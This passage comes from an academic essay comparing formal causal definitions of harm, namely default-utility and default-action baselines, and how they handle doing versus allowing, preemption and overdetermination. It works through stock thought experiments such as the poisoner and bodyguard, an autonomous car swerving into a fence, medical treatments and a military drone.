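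Changing the baseline may separate doing from allowing, depending on the baseline chosen. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) holds that an event harms a person if and only if it causes him to be worse off than he was before. The man was alive when the bodyguard made her choice and dead soon afterward, so she harms him if omissions can be causes. Zhou takes no position on which theory of causation is correct. *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* defends a different baseline, on which you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. The bodyguard did nothing, so she cannot have left the man worse off than that. This account separates her from Alice by changing only the baseline.

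Two formal definitions of harm published in 2022 include the baseline in the causal model. One uses a level of welfare as the baseline, and the other uses an action.

### A default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues add three things to a causal model. An outcome variable O covers everything that matters to the person concerned, a utility function u gives each outcome a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a default utility d sets the level below which an outcome can count as a harm. They call the result a causal utility model. Suppose that X = x happened and the outcome was O = o. Then X = x harms the person if there is an alternative value x′ for which two conditions hold:

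- H1. u(o) < d.
- H2. There is an outcome o′ such that X = x rather than x′ causes O = o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

It strictly harms her if a third condition also holds for the same x′:

- H3. u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have resulted from setting X to x′ and changing nothing else.

"Causes" in H2 has the contrastive meaning that Beckers and colleagues gave the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, so the test for o′ may hold some variables at their actual values, but the test for o″ cannot. Harm and strict harm therefore differ only when causation differs from but-for dependence and there are at least three possible outcomes.

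H1 distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit him, for instance by keeping a present he had no reason to expect. H2 requires a better alternative, and Beckers and colleagues show why with an example from the philosophical literature. Barney has a painful disease. He takes pill A but not pill B, which partially cures him. Both pills together would have cured him completely, and without pill A nothing would have helped. If full health is the default, taking pill A caused an outcome below the default, yet it clearly did him no harm. H2 gives the right answer because he would have been worse off without the pill. His failure to take pill B, however, satisfies all three conditions, since taking it would have cured him completely. On this definition, omissions can therefore harm people just as actions can.

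There is no general rule for choosing the default d. For example, people disagree about whether a doctor who euthanizes a patient in great pain harms him, and Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default. They regard this flexibility as an advantage. Halpern and his coauthors kept working on the problem, and Lang (2026), in *Causality, Harm, and Elections*, counts three successive definitions.

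### The car that hits the fence

The difference between harm and strict harm matters in a case about an autonomous car. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway and would hit it within eight seconds. The design standard allows a driver ten seconds to respond to an alert, so the software steers into the safety fence. This injures Bob, who is in the driver's seat, but much less severely than the collision would have.

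Let C = 1 if there is a stationary vehicle. Let F = 1 if the software steers into the fence and 0 if it does not intervene. FH and CH are 1 if the car hits the fence and the vehicle respectively. The equations are

F = C, FH = F, and CH = C and not-FH.

O, which is also Bob's utility, is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the vehicle, and 1 if it hits neither. The results below are for C = 1.

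| | Hits fence (FH) | Hits vehicle (CH) | Bob's outcome (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened (F = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F set to 0, with CH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F set to 0 alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the default is that Bob is unhurt, d = 1 and H1 holds, because 0.5 < 1. H2 holds because of the second row. CH was actually 0, so the definition of causation lets us hold it at 0, and Bob would then have been unhurt without the fence. So steering into the fence harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because H3 fails in the third row, where 0.5 is greater than 0.

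In the second row, the car drives straight on and misses the vehicle in front of it, which could not have happened on that road. This may be why Carlson and two other philosophers denied that a case with essentially the same structure involves any harm. Beckers and colleagues disagree. Under their distinction between harm and strict harm, the manufacturer can admit that the car harmed Bob but argue that the harm was justified, because not intervening would have strictly harmed him. A constraint against all harm would forbid both intervening and driving on, while a constraint against strict harm would forbid only driving on. Neither result depends on whether the software acted or let events take their course.

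Bob instead complains that the car didn't alert him, because he believes he could then have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. To represent this, we give F a third value, 2, for alerting the driver, and adjust the equations so that F = 2 leads to no collision and O = 1. All three conditions now hold for the contrast between F = 1 and F = 2 (H3 holds because 0.5 ≤ 1), so the car strictly harmed him.

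Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle who is right, but their conditions require only one suitable alternative. Adding an option to a model can therefore make an act count as a strict harm but can never stop it from counting as one. This gives a manufacturer an incentive to describe the car's options narrowly. If the designers could have included an earlier alert, a model limited to the two options they built in leaves out the decision that Bob is complaining about.

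The same issue arises for human rescuers. Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and accidentally breaks her arm. If the only alternative in the model is leaving her to drown, Veronica did not harm her. If the model includes a rescue without injury, the answer depends on the default. Veronica harmed Betty if the default is being safe and uninjured, but not if the default is drowning.

### A default action

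Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, ā. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action could have had. The probability is that of y* under the default action, given what we have learned from the actual outcome. The second factor is the amount by which y* would have been better, or zero if it would have been no better. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it. Benefit has the mirror-image formula, and the expected benefit of an action minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default.

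Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. They model this with three independent traits: half of all patients would recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2.

| Share of patients | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
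|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | lives | lives | lives |
| 0.10 | lives | lives | dies |
| 0.24 | dies | lives | lives |
| 0.06 | dies | lives | dies |
| 0.16 | dies | dies | lives |
| 0.04 | dies | dies | dies |

Under treatment 1, 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 of patients die, and under treatment 2, 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.20 die. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 0.8, so a rule based only on survival cannot choose between them. If the default action is no treatment, and survival has utility 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the share of patients who die under the treatment but would have lived without it. This is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.10 for treatment 2, which fits Richens and colleagues' claim that doctors prefer treatment 1.

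In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) get different numbers from the same example. They compare each treatment with every alternative and set the default utility to that of a cured patient. By their definition, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, namely those who would have survived treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills, including those who would otherwise have died of the disease. Both definitions favor treatment 1, but only theirs counts it as harming anyone. Richens and colleagues reply that when one drug works less well than another for some patients, people usually call it less beneficial for them rather than harmful.

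This disagreement is about doing and allowing. The 16% die of their disease, and the doctor allows their deaths by not giving them the drug that would have saved them. Beckers and colleagues count this as harm, while Richens and colleagues do not.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, although half of the patients die. By their own measure, withholding both treatments would harm the 46% of patients in the table who die untreated but would have lived under at least one treatment. They also point out that a doctor who wanted to minimize harm would prefer no treatment to treatment 2. That would be a bad policy, but Richens and colleagues do not recommend minimizing harm alone. They subtract a multiple of the expected harm from the expected utility, so treatment 2 still beats no treatment unless the multiple exceeds 3. Someone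 who wants a constraint against doing harm should also welcome the result that withholding treatment does not violate it, since a different duty can require doctors to treat their patients.

#### What the numbers require

The expected harm of 0.10 assumes that having the allergy is independent of whether a patient would recover untreated. Half of untreated patients live and a fifth of those on treatment 2 die, but these rates alone do not determine the harm, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The harm would be 0 if the allergy occurred only in patients who would have died untreated, and 0.20 if it occurred only in patients who would have recovered. A constraint that used this measure would therefore need a causal model that relates what would happen to the same person under different actions, which some forecasting models do not provide.

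Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise another problem in *Counterfactual Harm*. Their hypothetical example ranks a tuberculosis patient's possible outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 at rank 1, 5/6 at rank 4 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 at rank 2, 1/2 at rank 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 at rank 3, 1/6 at rank 6 | 3.5 |

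At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A doctor who switched treatments whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which harms most patients compared with no treatment.

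The cycle arises because the comparison includes only the number of patients who lose, not the size of their losses. Sawant and Stensrud identify this as a drawback of the definition they criticize. The formula of Richens and colleagues measures the size of the loss. If we use the ranks as utilities, expected benefit and expected harm are equal for every pair of options here, and the cycle disappears. But a doctor who gave harm any extra weight would then stay with whichever option was the default, so the choice of baseline would decide the treatment.

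Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define a treatment as harmful if its expected utility is lower than the standard treatment's. This definition gives a consistent ranking and doesn't require knowing how the same patient would fare under both treatments. However, it cannot distinguish the two treatments that each have a survival rate of 0.8, and it also has the earlier problem that a ranking of outcomes cannot express a constraint.

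### Alice and the bodyguard again

We can apply both definitions to the poisoning, where D = A × (1 − B), A = 1 and B = 0. Let the man's utility be 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies, and suppose the default utility d is 1, the utility of being alive. He dies, so his utility of 0 is below the default and H1 holds. Setting A to 0 would have saved him, and so would setting B to 1, so H2 and H3 hold for both Alice and the bodyguard, and each strictly harms him.

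No other default utility would separate them. H1 compares the man's outcome with d and includes nothing about anyone's conduct, so it holds for both women if d is above 0 and for neither if d is 0. H2 and H3 hold for both whatever d is. Beckers and colleagues say that the default utility should depend on the context, but that would not separate the women either, because Alice and the bodyguard act in the same context and affect the same man.

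A default utility can do more to separate doing from allowing when the possible victims are different people. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, five hospital patients will die without transplants, and the hospital could save them by kidnapping Billy, a healthy passer-by, and taking his organs. Beckers and colleagues suggest a default on which Billy and the patients "continue in their current state of health". They conclude that taking the organs harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms no one.

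The conclusion that leaving Billy alone is harmless holds only if the patients' default is dying without a transplant. They are currently ill but alive. If that is their default, their deaths fall below it, and not taking Billy's organs harms all five. Death is a reasonable description of what will happen to them if nobody intervenes, but making it the default amounts to choosing inaction as the baseline.

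A default action lets us state that choice explicitly. If the default for each woman is to do nothing, the harm in Alice's case is max{0, 1 − 0} = 1, because she poisoned the drink and the man would have lived if she had done nothing. The bodyguard did nothing, so the harm in her case is max{0, 0 − 0} = 0. If her default is instead to give the antidote, perhaps because it is her job, the harm becomes max{0, 1 − 0} = 1.

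| Baseline | Alice | Bodyguard |
|---|---|---|
| Default utility: the man lives | harms him | harms him |
| Default utility: the man dies | does not harm him | does not harm him |
| Default action: do nothing | harms him | does not harm him |
| Default action: do one's duty, which for the bodyguard is to give the antidote | harms him | harms him |

Only one of the four baselines reproduces the intuitive distinction, because it already distinguishes acting from not acting. The equations and the man's preferences are the same in every row. A formal definition of harm can therefore express the distinction between doing and allowing, but the distinction comes from the choice of baseline. This is also true of the causal account in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which measures the harm of an AI agent's decision by its expected outcome, given that a baseline decision had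 a harmless outcome. An agent that makes the baseline decision therefore does no harm.

#### How the inaction baseline compares with physical defaults

Using inaction as the baseline gives much the same verdicts as Colombo's self-contained networks with physical defaults, including in the mountain rescue cases. Stopping to free Charlie does not harm the two injured men on this baseline either, because they would also have died if the rescue worker had done nothing.

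The formula of Richens and colleagues does better than the self-contained test in two respects. Under the test, Carol, who made Alice's painless poison agonizing, counted as merely allowing the painful death until we gave the pain its own variable. The formula counts her as harming the man even without that variable, because his painful death is worse than the painless one he would have had if she had done nothing. The formula also compares only final outcomes, so a gunman counts as harming his victim whether or not the model includes the catch inside the gun. Including the catch could change the result of the self-contained test.

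This measure also shares some of the earlier failures. The man who stays sitting on someone's chest is doing nothing, so it does not count him as harming her when she suffocates. It counts the doctor who unplugs one patient to connect five others to the respirator as doing harm, just like the enemy who pulls away the net. And if a second poisoner would have killed the man anyway, the basic formula gives Alice a harm of zero.

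### Which action is the default?

Beckers and colleagues argue against default actions using the case of a doctor who prescribes a standard, very reliable medication. The patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed him, though by accident. But the doctor followed the clinical guidelines, which is the obvious default action, and comparing an action with itself always gives zero harm. A default utility avoids this problem because the patient's outcome can fall below the default even when the doctor does what is expected.

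Richens and colleagues reply that a question about harm is incomplete until someone specifies the comparison, just as asking whether a drug is effective makes little sense without specifying what it is more effective than. They claim only that no action is harmful compared with itself, not that the default action is harmless. In their version, a doctor follows the guidelines by giving treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the default is treatment 2, the harm is zero. But someone asking whether the treatment harmed the patient probably wants a comparison with no treatment. Under treatment 2, 20% of all patients die, including 10% of all patients who would have lived untreated, so the harm is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5.

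The reply answers the objection for the purpose of measuring harm. Beckers and colleagues still object that a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one, and that Richens and colleagues give no systematic way to choose it. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to default utilities, for which Beckers and colleagues offer no general rule.

The lack of a rule for choosing the baseline is a serious gap for a constraint. An analyst can report a drug's harm against several baselines, but a constraint has to permit or forbid prescribing it. The examples that Richens and colleagues give suggest that duties often fix the default. A bystander and a doctor each leave a patient untreated, and both patients die. The bystander has no duty of care, so the default is not to treat and the harm is zero. The doctor's guidelines require treatment 1, so that is the default. A fraction 0.50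 of all patients die if untreated, and 0.30 of all patients die if untreated but would live with treatment 1, so the harm is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

The doctor and the bystander both let a patient die, though it is reasonable to judge the doctor more severely. A default based on duty therefore has the same problem as Halpern and Hitchcock's normality rankings, which separated breaches of duty from other omissions. Beckers and colleagues regard harm as morally neutral, since a forest fire can harm people too, and they make the related criticism that Richens and colleagues confuse harm with blame.

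Their neutral definition also has an awkward consequence. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob, and a colleague who takes pity on him replaces it. If Bob's default is the amount he started with, his outcome is not below it, so H1 fails and the theft did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues accept this because they think calling the theft harmful confuses harm with wrongdoing. This view of harm is tenable, but it means that a constraint against harming people would not forbid a theft if someone else was sure to replace the money. The basic formula of Richens and colleagues also gives zero harm, since the colleague would have given Bob nothing if Alice had not robbed him. They count the theft as harmful only by using a version of the formula that holds the colleague's payment fixed.

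Making inaction the default for everyone would remove the need to consult duties. Richens and colleagues reject any single default for all situations, but they want to answer many different questions about harm, and applying a constraint against doing harm requires answering only one. With inaction as the default, the negligent doctor does not harm his patient, and his fault is failing in his duty to treat him. The doctor whose patient had the allergic reaction did cause harm, as Beckers and colleagues insist. But treatment 2 then has an expected harm of 0.10 before anyone takes it, and a constraint that forbade every action with some expected harm would rule out most of medicine. The constraint would need an exception for risks that patients accept, and neither the utilities nor the equations record whether a patient has accepted a risk.

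## What if the harm would have happened anyway?

If a second poisoner had been ready to act in case Alice didn't, the man would have died whatever she did. Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise then shows no difference in outcome between poisoning him and leaving him alone. Yet people don't think the second poisoner makes it permissible for Alice to kill him. Philosophers call this preemption, where one event causes the outcome and prevents another event from causing it. In overdetermination, both events occur and each is enough for the outcome. Modelers have a fairly good method for handling preemption, but it doesn't work for overdetermination.

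### A poisoner with a backup

Colombo takes the simplest case from Hitchcock. Alice poisons the drink, and a backup would have poisoned it if she had not. Let A = 1 if Alice poisons it, B = 1 if the backup does, and D = 1 if the man dies. The equations are

B = not-A and D = A or B.

| | Alice poisons (A) | Backup poisons (B) | Man dies (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
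| A set to 0, with B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that the death does not depend on what Alice did. Both of Colombo's definitions require dependence, so Alice neither does harm nor allows it. Even without that requirement, she would count as merely allowing the death. The network connecting A to D is not self-contained, because it includes B, which takes its deviant value when A takes its default. Either way, a constraint against doing harm would not apply to Alice, so any poisoner could avoid the constraint by hiring a backup poisoner.

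David Lewis and others responded to such cases by describing the outcome more precisely. If the backup would have acted a minute later or used a different dose, the man's death at that moment, from that amount of poison, does depend on Alice. Colombo objects that this relies on details that hardly seem to matter. It also counts too many people as causes, since a waiter who was slow to bring the drink would have caused the death at its exact time. Carolina Sartorio suggested instead that the death depends on the conduct of Alice and the backup as a group. As Colombo points out, this shows only that Alice belonged to a group that caused the death, not that she killed him, and the group also includes the backup, who did nothing.

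The third row shows a better solution, which Hitchcock calls "freezing". Alice's act affects the death directly and also through the backup, and the two effects cancel out. Holding B at its actual value of 0 isolates the direct effect, and the death then depends on the poisoning. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition includes this step in its second condition, AC2, so Alice's act counts as a cause. Freezing also fixes the self-contained test. Once B is a constant, the network from A to D contains only those two variables, and D = 0 when A = 0, so Alice does harm. This is the right result because the backup never acted, and his readiness to act should not change our description of what Alice did.

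Colombo concedes that some cases are harder. In one she cites from Schaffer, two wizards each cast a spell on the same day to turn a prince into a frog, and the laws of magic give effect only to the first spell of the day. The first wizard's spell seems to be the cause, but there is no intermediate event to hold fixed. She suggests that her account can "bite the bullet" and treat such cases as exceptions, because they rest on coincidences that rarely occur in ordinary life. That defense is reasonable for spells, but it would be a poor one for backups in general, which are common. For example, a dealer who sells poison to a known murderer can often say truthfully that the shop across the road would have sold it to him.

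### The heart attack and the cannonball

In late preemption, unlike cases where the backup never starts to act, the second threat is already on its way when the first one strikes. Beckers and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. The heart attack did not make things go worse for him overall, but it seems clear that it harmed him.

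Let H = 1 if he has a heart attack, C = 1 if the cannonball hits him, and D = 1 if he dies. With the equation D = H or C, freezing achieves nothing, because holding C at its actual value of 1 guarantees that he dies. The equation also treats the heart attack and the cannonball exactly alike, although only one of them killed him. Beckers and colleagues therefore add two variables. S = 1 if he dies of the heart attack, and K = 1 if the cannonball kills him, which it can do only if he is still alive:

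S = H, K = C and not-S, and D = S or K.

| | H | C | S | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H set to 0, with K held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row makes the heart attack a cause of the death. If being alive is the default, the heart attack also harmed him under the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. The cannonball is not a cause, because S = 1 and he is dead whether or not it hits him, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot change that.

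The third row describes a strange world, where a flaming cannonball hits a living man and fails to kill him. This matters if we add a normality ordering to the definition. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern discusses a case like the one where the assassin poisons the King's coffee only because she has seen the antidote. He excludes the world where she adds the poison without the antidote, because it contradicts the story and is much less normal than what happened. This lets him avoid saying that the antidote saved the victim. The same reasoning could exclude the world where the cannonball fails to kill the man, and the heart attack would then no longer count as a cause.

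### The drone and the refugees

Beckers and colleagues also give an example of practical importance. A military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp that it cannot identify with certainty. One of two nearby camps holds civilian refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone considers only the expected utility of the refugees and bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees' camp.

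To reconstruct the drone's decision, let p be the probability that the camp belongs to the rebels, and let the refugees' utility be 1 if they survive and 0 if they die. Their expected utility is 0 if the drone holds its fire, because they then die for certain, and p if it strikes. Striking therefore has the higher expected utility whenever p is above 0, even if the camp is almost certainly full of refugees.

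Once the drone has bombed the refugees, the equations are the same as for Batman, with the strike replacing the heart attack and the rebel attack replacing the cannonball. The refugees would have died anyway, but the strike killed them, and the definition implies that it harmed them. By contrast, if the default action is to hold fire, the basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of max{0, 0 − 0} = 0. Giving harm more weight in its calculation would therefore not have changed what the drone did.

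In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues measure harm by how far the actual utility falls below the default utility or the utility of the better alternative outcome, whichever is lower. The harm is 0 if the act did not cause the outcome. By this measure, striking has an expected harm of 1 − p. Holding fire has an expected harm of p, because if the camp is the rebels', a strike would have saved the refugees and holding fire counts as harming them. A drone that minimized harm in this sense would strike only if p were above one half.

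A constraint against doing harm would count only the first of these risks, and so might forbid the strike at much higher values of p. That policy is not obviously better, because refugees who knew they would otherwise certainly die would have reason to want a strike that gave them even a small chance of survival. It is right to count the bombing as something done to them, but that does not settle whether it was justified.

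### When holding a variable fixed gives the wrong answer

Freezing requires care. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank and two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot the soldier if the officer does not. The officer does not try, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

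Let R = 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, and let S1 and S2 be 1 if the first and second sharpshooters fire. Then S1 = R and S2 = not-R, and the soldier lives only if R = 1 and neither sharpshooter fires. Setting R to 1 gives S1 = 1, so the soldier still dies. But if we also hold S1 at its actual value of 0, nobody fires and he lives. The officer's omission is therefore a cause of the death under the modified definition. The default utility has to be above 0 for the sharpshooter who killed the soldier to have harmed him. With that default, the officer harmed him too, although nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

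Richens and colleagues conclude that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary but not sufficient for harming someone. For both Alice and the officer, we imagine that the agent behaved differently and that the hostile response still did not come. This seems legitimate for Alice because her poison killed the man, and illegitimate for the officer because nothing he did killed anyone. Holding variables fixed therefore relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm instead of explaining it.

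Colombo's test can fill this gap if it uses physical defaults. When S1 is held at 0 and R takes its default value of 0, the soldier still dies, so the network is not self-contained. The officer therefore counts at most as allowing the death, and arguably not even that, since a rescue would have failed. A constraint against doing harm doesn't apply to him.

### Two poisoners at once

Now suppose that nobody was waiting in reserve. Two poisoners, acting independently, each put a lethal dose in the drink. Let A1 and A2 be 1 if the first and second poisoner do so. Then

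D = A1 or A2,

with A1 = 1 and A2 = 1.

| First dose (A1) | Second dose (A2) | Man dies (D) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | what happened |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | intervention on A1 alone |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | intervention on A2 alone |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | intervention on both |

The equation has the same form as the one for the two rocks that hit the window together, so the modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same result. The two doses together are a cause, and each is part of that cause, but neither is a cause by itself.

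The same result holds for harm. The second condition in the definition of harm (H2) requires the act to cause the bad outcome, and neither dose causes the death by itself, so the harm is 0 for each poisoner. The two doses together have a harm of 1, but neither poisoner administered both. Colombo's definitions don't solve this problem either, because the death does not depend on either act, even when the other dose is held fixed at its actual value.

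A constraint against harming people by a single act would therefore permit both poisonings, although it would forbid either one alone. The problem also affects decisions under uncertainty. If Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that someone else has already put a lethal dose in the glass, the expected harm of adding hers is only 0.1. The more likely it is that someone else has poisoned the man, the less reason she has to hold back.

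### Forbidding people to be part of a cause

The obvious repair is to forbid any action that is part of a cause of harm, so that each poisoner violates the constraint. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier versions. The repaired constraint therefore forbids only actions that constraints based on the earlier versions would also forbid.

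The repair also works for large groups. Barry and Øverland imagine that Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty others each shovel a load of garden waste into the lake, and the rising water drowns him. Suppose forty loads would have been enough to kill him. Robinson would have lived if any twelve of the fifty-one people had held back, since that leaves thirty-nine loads, but not if only eleven had. Any twelve of them together are therefore a cause, which makes each of the fifty-one part of a cause.

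Barry and Øverland give a different reason for Tom to hold back, which is the chance that his load will be among the conditions that actually drown Robinson. If the loads go in one after another, the first forty drown him and the other eleven contribute nothing. If they all go in at once, each load probably contributes. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) compares this with Kagan's proposal that the chance of making a difference is what matters. Suppose a shop orders 25 more chickens for every 25 it sells, and 67 customers buy one each, knowing the total. If one customer stayed away, the shop would still order 50 chickens, and they would still be killed. No customer makes a difference, so Kagan's proposal gives none of them a reason to refrain. Barry and Øverland's proposal gives a reason to the first 50 but not to the last 17. In a simple model that ignores the order of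 sales, the repaired constraint applies to all 67, because any 18 refusals would have reduced sales to 49.

The 2019 paper doubts that the last 17 have no reason to refrain. It also objects that a reason based on probability is easily outweighed when the chance of contributing is small, and that in cases such as climate change, one person's contribution may be too slight to explain what is wrong with making it. These objections matter less for the two poisoners, each of whom supplied enough to kill, but they show that a reason weighted by probability is much weaker than a constraint.

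#### Unequal contributions

The repair is still incomplete when contributions are unequal. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kilograms, and the fish die. Whether B is a cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

| Amount that kills the fish | Without A's pollutant | Without B's pollutant | Company A | Company B |
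|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 60 kg, fish live | 100 kg, fish live | cause | cause |
| 80 kg | 60 kg, fish live | 100 kg, fish die | cause | not even part of a cause |
| 50 kg | 60 kg, fish die | 100 kg, fish die | part of a cause | part of a cause |

As the fish become more fragile, B goes from being a cause to having no causal role, and then to being part of a cause. It is hard to see why a constraint should forbid B's dumping in the first and third rows but not in the second. Halpern observes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause in the second row as well. He suggests using a separate measure of blame that accounts for how much B knew about what A was dumping. That may be a good way to assess B afterward, but if a separate measure is needed, the definition of causation does not by itself identify everyone a constraint should cover.

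Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, shows that the result can also depend on options that nobody took. Suppose Jane gives a man half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. If the model allows Julie to give nothing, her act alone is a cause, because he would have survived Jane's half dose. Jane's act is not even part of a cause. But if the model allows Julie only a half dose or a whole one, both women would have to act differently to save him, with Jane giving nothing and Julie giving half. Jane's act is then part of a cause, although both women did exactly what they did in the first model.

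The size of Jane's dose has a similarly abrupt effect. Suppose Julie gives a full lethal dose and could have given none. Jane then has no causal role if she gives 99% of a lethal dose, but becomes part of a cause if she gives 100%. Dyrkolbotn proposes treating causes as contributions, so that Jane counts whether she gives 1% or 99%. He also argues for a "principle of presumption", roughly that we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. There is no such evidence here, because nothing diverted or neutralized Jane's poison. A constraint based on contributions would rightly cover Jane, but it would also need a threshold below which a contribution no longer matters.

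#### Adding variables for how the death came about

Another way to make each poisoner a full cause is to add variables that describe how the man died, as Halpern does for the forest fire with lightning and a match. Let P1 = 1 if only the first dose is in the drink, P2 = 1 if only the second is, and P12 = 1 if both are. The man dies if any of the three is 1. Both doses are in the drink, so P1 = 0, P2 = 0 and P12 = 1. If we set A1 to 0 while holding P1 and P2 at 0, then P12 = 0 and he lives, so the first dose is a cause. The second is a cause for the same reason.

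However, a modeler could add only P2. The equations are then

P2 = A2 and not-A1, and D = A1 or P2.

Setting A1 to 0 while holding P2 at 0 gives D = 0, so the first dose is a cause. Setting A2 to 0 does not change D, because A1 is still 1. The second dose is not part of a cause either, because AC3, the minimality condition, excludes any combination that includes the first dose.

| Variables in the model | First poisoner | Second poisoner |
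|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 and D | part of a cause | part of a cause |
| with P1, P2 and P12 added | cause | cause |
| with only P2 added | cause | neither |

Halpern regards this as a strength of the definition, because he thinks the choice of variables shows what the modeler cares about. Someone who adds only P2 cares only about whether the first dose was responsible. That is reasonable for explaining a particular event, but not for a constraint, because all three models make the same predictions about who dies, and anyone defending the second poisoner would choose the last one. A constraint would at least have to require that a model treat similar acts the same way.

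### Definitions that count each act as a cause

The two earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions count both poisoners as causes without any added variables. They allow variables to be held at values they did not actually take, so we can suppose that the second poisoner did nothing (A2 = 0). The man then dies if A1 = 1 and lives if A1 = 0, so the first dose is a cause. The same argument applies to the second dose.

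Andreas and Günther (2022) reach the same verdict without supposing that either dose was absent. They start with a model that contains the equation but no information about what happened. Adding the first dose to this model implies the death, so the first dose is a cause. Beckers shows that Andreas and Günther's 2025 definition also counts each of two such events as a cause. The second dose may be set aside as a deviant fact because they generally treat events as more deviant than omissions.

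A constraint based on any of these definitions would forbid both poisonings, which is an advantage. But each definition has problems in other cases. Andreas and Günther's 2025 definition is among those that exempted the trainee assassin whose backup was a police marksman. The earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions count too many things as causes, which Halpern illustrates with an election. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. Suppose eight of A's supporters had voted for C, making the result 9 to 2 to 8. If one of B's supporters had also switched to C, A and C would have tied on 9. So under the earlier definitions, that person's vote for B was a cause of A's victory. If A's victory were harmful, the constraint would forbid voting for B. The modified definition avoids this because it does not allow us to move the eight votes.

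### Two rescuers who both stay still

Omissions can overdetermine a harm too. Suppose that a man is trapped under a beam that two people could lift together but neither could lift alone. Two people are standing nearby, neither moves, and he dies. Let R1 and R2 be 1 if the first and second person try to lift the beam. Then

D = not-(R1 and R2),

with R1 = 0 and R2 = 0.

If we set only R1 or only R2 to 1, the beam stays where it is and D = 1. He lives only if both change, so the two omissions together are the cause, and each is part of it. This is the same result as for the two poisoners, because the equation is the same except for its labels. If we let F1 and F2 be 1 when the two people fail to help, then D = F1 or F2.

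A constraint against being part of a cause would therefore forbid staying still beside the beam just as it forbids poisoning the drink. To avoid this, the constraint would have to use the defaults as well. We could extend Colombo's test to groups by setting all of a group's actions to their defaults at once. If both poisoners do nothing, the man lives, so the network is self-contained and together they do harm. If both rescuers do nothing, the trapped man dies, so the network is not self-contained and together they allow harm. The constraint could then forbid being part of a cause only when the group does harm. This seems the most promising repair for these cases, although it would still have the gaps that appear when contributions are unequal.

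It is less clear whether each rescuer allowed the death than whether each poisoner did wrong. Each rescuer can truthfully say that he could not have prevented the death, because lifting the beam took both of them and the other did not try. But if one had tried, the death would have depended only on whether the other helped. If either rescuer could have lifted the beam alone, the death would depend on each omission, so each would be a full cause.

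### Harm along some paths but not others

Richens and colleagues hold things fixed in their own way, using a measure they call path-specific harm. The analyst chooses a default action and which causal paths to include. Variables respond along those paths as if the agent had taken the default action, and along all other paths to what she actually did. As in the basic formula, the harm is how much better the resulting outcome would have been than the actual one. Including every path gives the total harm, while including only the direct path from the act to the outcome gives the direct harm.

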